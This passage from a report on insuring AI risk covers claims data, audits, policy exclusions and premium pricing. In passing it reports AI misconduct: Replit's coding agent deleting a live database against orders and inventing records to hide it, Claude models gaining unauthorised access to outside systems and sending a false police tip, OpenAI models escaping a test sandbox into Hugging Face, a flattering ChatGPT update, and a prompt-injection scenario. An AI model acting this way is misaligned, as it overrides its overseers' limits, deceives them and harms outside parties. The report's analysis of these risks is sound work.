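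Without that link, an insurer might be able to defend a surcharge for a model that fails badly, but the size of the surcharge would be a guess. Tests may still be useful. Cyber insurers once had no published evidence on external scans, and Gallagher Re later found that scans could pick out the worst fifth of companies.

Such a study will be harder to run on AI models because there are so few of them. An insurer whose 10,000 clients use five models between them has only five model scores to compare with claims. The model with the best score would have the fewest claims one time in five by luck alone. It might also have fewer claims because its customers use it for safer work.

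An insurer would learn more by giving its clients' own AI agents the same short evaluation and comparing the clients' insurance claims a year later. Clients that use the same model with different safeguards would allow a meaningful comparison. There are too few AI developers to compare in this way, so their insurers would have to rely heavily on judgement, as nuclear insurers do.

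## What AI losses have looked like so far

To compare AI test results with claims, an insurer would first need a record of claims. Cyber insurers have large claims records. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), for example, draws on more than 100,000 policyholders. Most public evidence of AI losses comes from news reports, lawsuits and surveys.

### Incident databases and lawsuits

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), the broker WTW found that recorded AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total passed the 2024 total before the year ended.

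These databases show what can go wrong, but they rarely contain enough detail to price the risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The summary doesn't include a cost, and it was out of date eight days later, when Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

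Many incidents never become public. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing AI agent may keep producing plausible but wrong answers instead of crashing, and the company using it may not notice. A company that does notice has little reason to tell anyone. Press attention also distorts the count of known incidents, since journalists may report more of them when AI is in the news and fewer once failures become routine.

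Lawsuits show who claims to have suffered a loss, but the totals depend on what counts as an AI case. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 suits filed by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. They also searched a George Washington University database for cases involving generative or frontier AI and found only 173 filed from 2023 to 2025. Gallagher Re counts more than 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning.

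A lawsuit is also only an allegation, and many end in private settlements months or years after the incident, so the public never learns the cost. An insurer can lose money even on a case its client wins, because liability policies typically cover legal defence.

### What insurers can see

Insurers' own records should fill some of these gaps, but AI losses are hard to find in them. According to Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, many of these losses will look like familiar claims, such as fraud or negligent advice.

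Losses may also lag behind the growth in risk, as Allianz's *AI Risk* describes. In a survey reported in Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, one in five insurance respondents had a client that suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

The one in five is a share of respondents, not of clients. About 1.1% of clients would have had a loss that year if each respondent had 20 clients, or about 0.11% if each had 200. An insurer's price would differ tenfold between the two cases.

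### Incidents per unit of use

People are using AI much more, so a rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming less reliable. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of use, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts it banned. The use index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. The researchers count business spending twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

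By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26. Relative to 2023, incidents per unit of use were therefore

3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

which is a fall of about 80%.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the other, where only the two companies' disclosures remained in the incident index. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023. The test shows that no single series produces the result, but all 45 versions draw on the same nine series, so it can't reveal an error that affects most of those series.

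Such errors could be large. The amount of data that models process has grown partly because newer models "reason" at length before answering and because Google runs AI on every search. If real use grew eightfold rather than nineteenfold, and the share of incidents recorded in the series halved between 2023 and 2025, then actual incidents would have grown about 7.5-fold and the rate of incidents relative to use would hardly have changed.

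The only comparison within one company comes from OpenAI, whose moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about 12%. Misuse per message may have fallen further, since OpenAI may also have become better at catching it.

Trout and colleagues cautiously conclude only that use is growing faster than incidents. They acknowledge that they have just three yearly data points, that the incident index mixes near misses with actual harm, and that it mostly reflects consumers, while their plan is for business insurance. Both indices start at 1, so they can't be used to estimate how many incidents to expect per million tasks.

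Even if the 80% fall is right, an insurer charging a fixed price per client could lose money. A client whose use grew as fast as the index would have almost four times as many incidents as in 2023. To adjust the premium, the insurer would need to know how much the client uses AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their clients run or what they use them for.

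Trout and colleagues also think the largest losses are getting larger. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful death suits in 2025. That may be true, but the largest loss tends to grow as the number of incidents grows. If one incident in 10,000 costs over $10 million, the chance of at least one such loss is about 10% among 1,000 incidents and 32% among 3,800.

### Six cases

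Individual cases can show who paid and what an auditor might have found beforehand.

| Case | Loss | Who bore it | Could an audit have found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic | Yes, with access to records of its training data |
| Death of a ChatGPT user | A life; any damages could run to millions of dollars | The family, and OpenAI for any damages | Partly, by testing long conversations |
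| Air Canada's chatbot | About C$800 | Air Canada | Yes, by comparing its answers with the refund policy |
| Google's search summaries | Tens of millions of dollars in contracts, by the plaintiff's account | Wolf River Electric, and Google for any damages | Only as a general error rate |
| Replit's coding agent | A deleted database | The user | Yes, by checking the agent's permissions |
| Claude's false police tip | Staff time | Philadelphia police and Anthropic | Yes, by reading the agent's instructions |

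In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books to settle the copyright class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. An auditor could have found the pirated copies without resolving the harder legal question about training, but would have needed access to the company's training data. Brundage and colleagues propose that access only for their two deepest levels of audit.

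In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. That month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It denied responsibility for his death. Testers could have found this weakness by simulating long conversations, but they couldn't have estimated how many deaths would follow or whether a court would hold the company liable. Trout and colleagues think such suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

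**Wrong advice.** Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about refunds for bereavement travel, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay compensation. An auditor could have asked the chatbot common questions and compared the answers with the airline's website. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably didn't use a frontier model. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how often today's models make mistakes than of who is liable for them.

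**False statements.** The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that it lost contracts because Google's AI search feature generated false claims about it. An auditor could have sampled searches to estimate how often the feature makes false claims about businesses, but would have been very unlikely to find the ones about Wolf River.

In July 2025, a user told Replit's coding agent to stop making changes. The agent deleted the user's live database anyway and, according to Trout and colleagues, invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. An auditor could have seen that the agent was able to delete live data, even without predicting the deception. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

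In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

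In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out made-up tasks on random web pages when it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police through a website. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

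Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An auditor could have noticed this gap or asked why the test needed real websites. A short trial run could easily have missed the problem, because it appeared only when the model reached a page with a suitable form.

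These cases make auditors look more capable than they would have been in practice, because it is now clear what they should have checked. Before an agent deleted a database, for example, an auditor might have faced a thousand permissions with no sign of which one mattered. The six cases are also well known partly because their causes are easy to explain.

The cases do not help estimate an average cost. The largest payment, the copyright settlement, was more than two million times the smallest, so any average would depend almost entirely on whether the sample included it.

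### Kenneally's 92%

In several of these cases, nobody broke into anything. Erin Kenneally, who runs the company DLTASKOP, argues that this is typical. She examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them (92%), she judged that having standard cyber controls in place beforehand would not have helped. In the other 28, she thought they would have helped in part. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports these figures from an interview with Kenneally and one of her papers.

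Her explanation is convincing because multi-factor authentication and patching can't show whether an AI system's answer is correct. A lawyer can submit a citation invented by AI without any breach of the firm's security. The risk modelling company CyberCube similarly says in *Machine State of Mind* that AI can cause harm even when it works as designed and nobody attacks it.

The exact percentage deserves less trust. DLTASKOP aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so Kenneally gains if insurers decide that their existing tools don't work. CyberCube also sells models to insurers. Kenneally had already argued in *Artificial Insurance* that existing insurance and controls suited AI poorly. She may still be right, but someone without a product to sell should repeat the exercise.

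The 92% depends on her judgement of what would have happened with a control in place, and on which controls count as standard. Limiting what each account can do is ordinary security practice, and it could have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database. For their study of AI insurance policies, Leung and colleagues had three people classify each entry independently and then discuss disagreements. Using the same method here would show how much the figure depends on one person's view.

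The record of AI losses also depends on which incidents reach the databases. People submit incidents because AI caused or worsened the harm, so they may leave out ordinary ransomware attacks in which criminals used AI to write the malware. An insurer's claims could include many more of these attacks.

Finally, Kenneally counted incidents rather than losses, and the share of losses that involved preventable incidents could be higher or lower. If the 28 incidents where controls would have helped cost an average of $1 million, and the other 329 cost an average of $85,000, each group would account for about half of the total. But the 28 could also account for a smaller share of losses than of incidents. Cyber controls do little about harmful outputs, such as dangerous advice, which she found were a small share of incidents but a much larger share of the most severe ones.

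An insurer can still conclude that a good cybersecurity audit is of little help in judging whether a client's AI gives bad advice. Kenneally's study doesn't test whether an AI audit would be more useful.

### How much data a relativity needs

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether clients that pass an AI audit make fewer claims than those that fail. If the yearly claim rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of policy-years it needs in each group is roughly

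n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140.

Nobody knows the right claim rates for AI. For cyber insurance, Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) includes yearly rates from 0.85 to 5.39 claims per 100 policies for clients in Europe and the UK.

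The table assumes that half of the firms pass the audit and that one firm's claims don't affect another's.

| Claim rates | Policy-years in each group | Time with 5,000 deployers | Time with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | Under a year | About 460 years |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 | 5.5 years | About 5,500 years |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 | 4.7 years | About 4,700 years |

A large insurer of deployers could therefore detect a big difference quickly. If the difference were smaller or claims were rarer, detecting it would take about five years, and by then the insurer's clients would be using different models. An insurer of developers could never collect enough data to detect a difference.

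Measuring a difference also takes more data than detecting one. With 1,140 policy-years in each group, the insurer should expect about 23 claims from clients that passed and 46 from those that failed. The measured ratio would be 2, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.3, so the right discount for passing could be anywhere from 10% to 53%. Narrowing the ratio to between about 1.7 and 2.4 would take about 8,400 policy-years in each group.

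These figures cover only the number of claims. The insurer would probably need far more data to learn whether passing the audit also reduces the average loss.

Shared models also reduce how much an insurer can learn from each record. Suppose 5,000 deployers are spread evenly over five models, and claims from clients using the same model have a correlation of just 0.01. The insurer would learn about as much about the average claim rate as from 455 unrelated clients. When ranking clients, it could avoid much of this problem by comparing only those that use the same model, but it would still be unsure of the average claim rate.

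### Near misses

An insurer could learn faster from near misses, which are failures that could have caused a loss but didn't. If 20% of the clients that pass an audit have a near miss each year, compared with 40% of those that fail, about 80 clients in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of those actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model a hacking task, live internet access and none of the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't predict how often a customer service agent would take unsanctioned actions.

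The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in 47,000. A fourth incident was in records that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found no others as severe. That brings the rate to one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added records came from other kinds of work. All four incidents also involved tests built by the same outside partner, with the same type of configuration error, so an insurer can learn less from them than from four unrelated failures.

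Ranking clients by near misses can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose one deployer records 200 near misses a year, and one in 1,000 of its failures leads to a claim because staff check the agent's work. Another records 50, but one in 100 of its failures leads to a claim. The insurer should expect 0.2 claims a year from the first deployer and 0.5 from the second. Clients that look harder for failures will report more of them, and a discount for low numbers would encourage clients to stop looking.

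### Pooling records

Telling 2% from 4% takes 2,280 policy-years of data. An insurer with 228 AI clients would need ten years to collect that much, but ten such insurers could do it in one year by pooling their data. Trout and colleagues say that US law already lets insurers share claims data and that the main obstacle is competition. They want a common database that records details such as the model involved, the cause and the estimated loss.

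To calculate relativities, insurers would also need data on the clients that had no incident, how much each client used AI, and how each did on the same audit. Trout and colleagues also suggest a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's for aviation. That might encourage more reporting and would help engineers find common causes. But an insurer couldn't connect an anonymous report to a client's audit result unless someone kept a confidential link between them.

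Companies may still hide their worst near misses. Trout and colleagues expect governments will have to require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

Pooling records helps insurers less with developers, because they would all be adding records of the same few companies. Insurers could use near misses to compare how often developers' models take unauthorised actions, but they would still need evidence of what rare, large losses cost. Even a complete record of Claude's unauthorised actions would not have helped an insurer predict Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books.

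## How insurers treat AI risk in contracts today

Most insurers have not yet priced AI risk because they have so few claims to learn from. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent cover, meaning cover under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI losses. Some insurers have since begun to exclude AI from those policies. A few specialists sell affirmative cover, which specifies the AI losses the insurer will pay for.

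### Silent cover

A client with silent cover pays nothing extra for its AI risk, and its insurer usually doesn't know how large that risk is. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The association warned that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. Only one in five businesses told Deloitte they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two results may be consistent, because a firm can manage a simple chatbot well without being ready for agents.

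Silent cover also leaves both sides unsure what the insurer will pay for. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a company's AI agent obeys them. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to the company's systems, but the agent had permission to use them. Leung and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such an attack counts as unauthorized access.

A similar problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS describes a review, with input from roughly 700 security chiefs, that recommended firms check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, a policy may not cover what a company's own AI agent does without permission.

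An auditor can find out how a client uses AI, but the insurer can't set a price from those findings until it has decided which losses to cover.

### The 2026 exclusions

Most US insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). These policies cover a business that injures someone or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026.

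| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Trout and colleagues point out that this definition groups a tool that writes text with an agent that moves money. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. If an engineer uses a chatbot to draft part of a safety manual and a machine later injures a worker, an insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

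The forms would affect some known AI cases much more than others. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would exclude a defamation claim like Wolf River Electric's against Google, and CG 40 47 would also exclude a wrongful death claim like the Raine family's. But the refund Air Canada had to pay was a purely financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover even without these exclusions.

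More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but doesn't require them to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. But some insurers had started using exclusions by September, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

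Some exclusions are much broader than ISO's. W.R. Berkley's applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose cover because the person suing it alleges that it used AI. ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. The chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

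CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association chart that makes insurers' retreat from AI risk look more complete than it is. The chart compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a client needs only one policy to cover each risk. For example, cyber policies still cover privacy breaches involving AI, so it matters little that employment policies don't.

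An exclusion applies to careful and careless clients alike, so an audit helps neither unless the insurer will remove the exclusion for clients that pass. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for systems that meet a recognised standard. An insurer could restore cover without working out a precise discount, but it would still have to charge for the risk it took back.

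### What insurers sell

Leung and colleagues found 14 affirmative AI products and add-ons on the market by May 2026. They relied on what insurers said publicly, often in marketing, so their results probably overstate what clients could collect. Different insurers emphasise different risks, such as invented answers, declining accuracy or fake videos of executives. CSIS gives these details of some of the main products:

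| Insurer | What the product covers | Limit per client |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla | Underperformance, invented or inaccurate output, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not given |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performing below an agreed level | Not given |
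| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not given |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover within seven existing products | Not given |

AXA XL offers an add-on to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models. It excludes companies that use an outside service such as ChatGPT, so it would not cover many deployers.

Insurers publish limits more readily than prices. CSIS reports no premiums, and Trout and colleagues say only that AI insurance products are expensive, in short supply and often narrow in scope. They think the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher.

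Munich Re's product comes closest to pricing from test results. The insurer and the client agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the insurer pays if the system misses it. Suppose a lender's AI tool screens 20,000 mortgage applications a year, and the insurer agrees to pay $1,000 for each error beyond 2% of applications. If the error rate rises to 3%, the insurer will owe $200,000 for the 200 extra errors. If the insurer puts the chance of that at 5%, the expected loss is $10,000.

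The contract pays for the errors themselves, so the insurer doesn't have to guess how many will lead to claims. It still has to estimate whether the tool will do as well on next year's applicants as it did in the test. The contract wouldn't pay if a rejected applicant sued the lender for discrimination. Trout and colleagues expect such guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

### Certification as a condition of cover

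AIUC links insurance to outside checks most explicitly. It insures only clients certified against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote, and outside testers evaluate those clients' systems every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

To be certified under AIUC-1, a client has to reach set scores in standardised tests. The better-known ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark. It also doesn't mention invented answers, while AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against them, such as filters that check answers against sources. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so its tests should go out of date less quickly than those in a yearly audit.

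This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose the conflict and list disadvantages of AIUC-1, including that it is demanding and changes often. AIUC also has conflicting incentives in setting the standard, because a strict one may lose it customers while a lenient one could lead to more claims.

AIUC requires its clients to be certified, so it has no uncertified clients whose losses it could use as a comparison. This makes it hard to learn whether certification reduces losses. If scores vary enough, AIUC could compare the losses of clients that barely pass with those of clients that pass easily. This would also show whether it has grounds to use the scores in setting prices.

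Other insurers rely on cheaper checks. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask structured questions about how a client governs its AI. The client assesses itself, much as it would on the forms that cyber insurers have used for years.

Armilla is a managing general agent, and the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis back its policies. The syndicates may therefore have more reason than Armilla to want a strict check.

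### Pricing a million conversations

Trout and colleagues' premium formula shows how an insurer could use test results to set a price. It multiplies the expected loss by factors for the system's features, the client's sector and shared causes, then adds a profit margin.

Suppose a company's AI agent has one million conversations with customers a year, and tests find one harmful failure per 100,000. The insurer should expect ten harmful failures. If one in 50 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $40,000, then

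expected loss = 10 × (1/50) × $40,000 = $8,000

With a profit margin of 20% and the other factors at 1, the premium is $8,000 / 0.80 = $10,000.

If one failure in five leads to a claim, the premium is $100,000. No test of the model measures that fraction, which depends partly on whether staff catch the mistake and whether the customer sues.

| Failures that lead to a claim | Claims per year | Premium | Saving if the failure rate halves |
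|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.2 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.5 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The fraction also determines how much a safer system is worth, as the last column shows. The cheapest security audit in Panda and colleagues' research cost $5,000. If an audit at that price led the client to halve its failures, it would only just cover its price in the first row and would return ten times its price in the last.

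Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to match the discounts that cyber insurers give for good security, which can reach 25%, or $2,500 on a $10,000 premium. An insurer that can't tell the first row of the table from the last could misprice a policy by much more than that.

The insurer could find out by selling some policies. If it sold this cover to 50 such companies at $10,000 each, it would collect $500,000. It should expect ten claims costing $400,000 in total if the fraction is one in 50, or 100 claims costing $4 million if it is one in five. A year or two of claims would easily be enough to tell these cases apart, although lawsuits can take longer to arrive. The insurer would learn the right level for this kind of agent, but not necessarily for one that gives medical advice.

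The formula could also lead an insurer to count a safeguard twice. Suppose the agent has a filter that halves its failures, and the tests found one failure per 100,000 with the filter on. If the insurer then halves the premium for the filter, it will charge $5,000 for an expected loss of $8,000. It should give credit only for safeguards that were absent or switched off during the test.

Even an accurate price may be more than clients want to pay. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. An extra 10% on a $20,000 policy is $2,000, a fifth of the lowest premium in the table.

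### One failure, many clients

The example assumes that clients' losses are unrelated. But three developers hold over 80% of the enterprise market, so many of an insurer's clients probably depend on the same one. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made a ChatGPT model flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A client's own safeguards might have limited the harm, but its auditor couldn't have prevented the update.

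Trout and colleagues point out that most companies that build products on these models keep a backup from another provider. That should help during an outage, but it should help less when a model gives plausible wrong answers, because the company may not realise it needs to switch.

A legal change can also raise claims for every client at once. If a court made it easier to sue over AI mistakes, the fraction of failures that lead to claims could rise from one in 50 to one in five, even though the agents would be no less safe and their test results would still be correct.

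Trout and colleagues' formula accounts for shared causes by multiplying the client's own expected loss by a factor. A client that halved its failure rate would therefore pay half as much for shared failures too, even if a fault in the underlying model remained just as likely and just as costly to the insurer.

For now, insurers deal with shared failures mainly through low limits and exclusions. A limit caps what each client can claim, but not the total across clients. An insurer with 400 clients using the same model, each with a $25 million limit, could in theory owe $10 billion. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

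Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start in the underlying model. To apply this exclusion, an insurer would have to determine whether the model or the client's own setup caused a wrong answer. An investigator might rerun the same request on the model without the client's setup, but would need detailed records of what the agent received and did. An auditor could check that the client keeps such records before the insurer sells the policy, which would be useful even if the audit didn't affect the price.

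The exclusion could also leave deployers with large losses. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although they protect customers against some intellectual property claims. Suppose a deployer pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a fault in the model. It could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. If its insurer excludes such faults, the deployer would bear at least $4.8 million of the loss.

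Contracts also need to define what counts as a single event. Suppose an AI agent gives the same wrong answer to 200 customers, who each claim $40,000, and the policy pays up to $1 million per event and $10 million per year. The insurer owes $1 million if the claims count as one event and $8 million if they count as 200 separate events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

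### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

AI developers have little insurance for their size. OpenAI has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

No comparable figure for Anthropic seems to be public. CSIS says the company is paying the $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't fully pay for it, so insurers may have covered part of it.

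In the papers it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, and that no single insurer might have the capacity to cover it, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed that it had promised to compensate some parties for losses without a cap. Companies are expected to list every serious risk in such filings, so the warning isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

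Anthropic can pay for ordinary lawsuits itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough for 87 settlements the size of its copyright settlement. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Much of the money may therefore be unavailable when a claim arrives.

A catastrophe could cost far more. Anthropic says in its S-1 filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Trout and colleagues mention AI-assisted bioterrorism as one possibility, and put direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the US alone at over $10 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 1% of that.

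Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover its own risks. A captive can help a company set money aside, but under Trout's proposal a developer could not meet an insurance requirement with a captive that it alone owned.

### Proposals for catastrophic losses

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they suggest that developers insure one another through a mutual and that the government pay for what the mutual can't cover.

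They also consider catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. Some researchers hope the interest rates on these bonds would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. But investors know much less than AI developers do, so someone would still have to assess the risk before investors could price the bonds sensibly. The bonds are also expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

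In September 2026, CSIS recommended that Congress design government cover for AI catastrophes now but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. As with nuclear power, private insurers would pay first and the industry second, with the government covering the rest. CSIS warns that the law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Unclear terms can lead to long disputes, as when the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years fighting over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

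CSIS also admits that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, because a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies, while a reactor accident happens in one known place. Officials might struggle to decide which of those companies' losses to count as part of the catastrophe.

CSIS makes three other recommendations:

- **An incident database.** A federal agency would collect anonymous reports of routine incidents, and companies in healthcare and critical infrastructure would have to report severe ones.
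- **A review of exclusions.** State and federal officials would map which AI losses businesses can't insure, recommend how broad exclusions should be, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
- **Licensed verifiers.** Governments would license independent verification organisations and speed up work on the standards they use.

CSIS argues that licensed verifiers would fix the most basic problem in AI insurance, which is that insurers can't see how clients use AI. Fathom, which developed the idea, sponsored the research. The argument is plausible for companies that deploy AI, but a verifier can't reduce the largest possible loss from a shared model.

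Verification might also lower premiums without making AI safer. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a verified company wasn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. If this prevented half of the claims against the customer service agent, its premium would fall from $10,000 to $5,000 even if the agent failed as often as before. The insurer would be right to charge less, but the customers the agent harmed would bear more of the losses.

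The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers were already paying some claims and a specialist market would grow as it did for cyber. They may be right about ordinary losses at companies that deploy AI. But the small amount of cover available to OpenAI is a reason to doubt that such a market will grow soon for AI developers.

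### Eligibility without a price

For catastrophic losses, an audit may be more useful for deciding whom to insure than for setting premiums. For example, an insurer or a mutual could refuse to cover a developer that left its model weights open to theft, without knowing how likely a catastrophe was.

Governments could provide some of the evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government covering the largest losses could give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. These scores could be enough to set a threshold, even if the insurer never saw the tests.

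However, an auditor deciding which developers are eligible for insurance can find reasons to reject some, but can't show that those that pass have an acceptably small chance of causing a catastrophe. If all five members of a mutual passed the same audit, they could still share a danger that no auditor knew how to look for. The mutual would also still have to decide how much money to collect, though it could refund any surplus, as nuclear insurers do.

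The threat of refusing cover also works only if the developer needs cover. A small company turned away by AIUC could lose customers who insist on insurance, but a developer with $131 billion may go without. If a mutual of five developers that each promised $3 billion expelled one, it would shrink from $15 billion to $12 billion, and the expelled developer could keep building models. Trout's proposed legal requirement to carry cover would stop developers from going without, but an insurer would then be under great pressure to approve them, because refusing cover could shut down one of the world's largest companies.

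A mutual could avoid such an all-or-nothing decision by making a developer that failed bear more of its own losses until it fixed the faults. It might have to pay the first $5 billion of losses from any accident, for example, while other developers paid the first $1 billion. The mutual could set that rule without knowing the chance of an accident, and the developer would have a financial reason to fix the faults. But the extra $4 billion would add little incentive to prevent accidents large enough to bankrupt the developer anyway.
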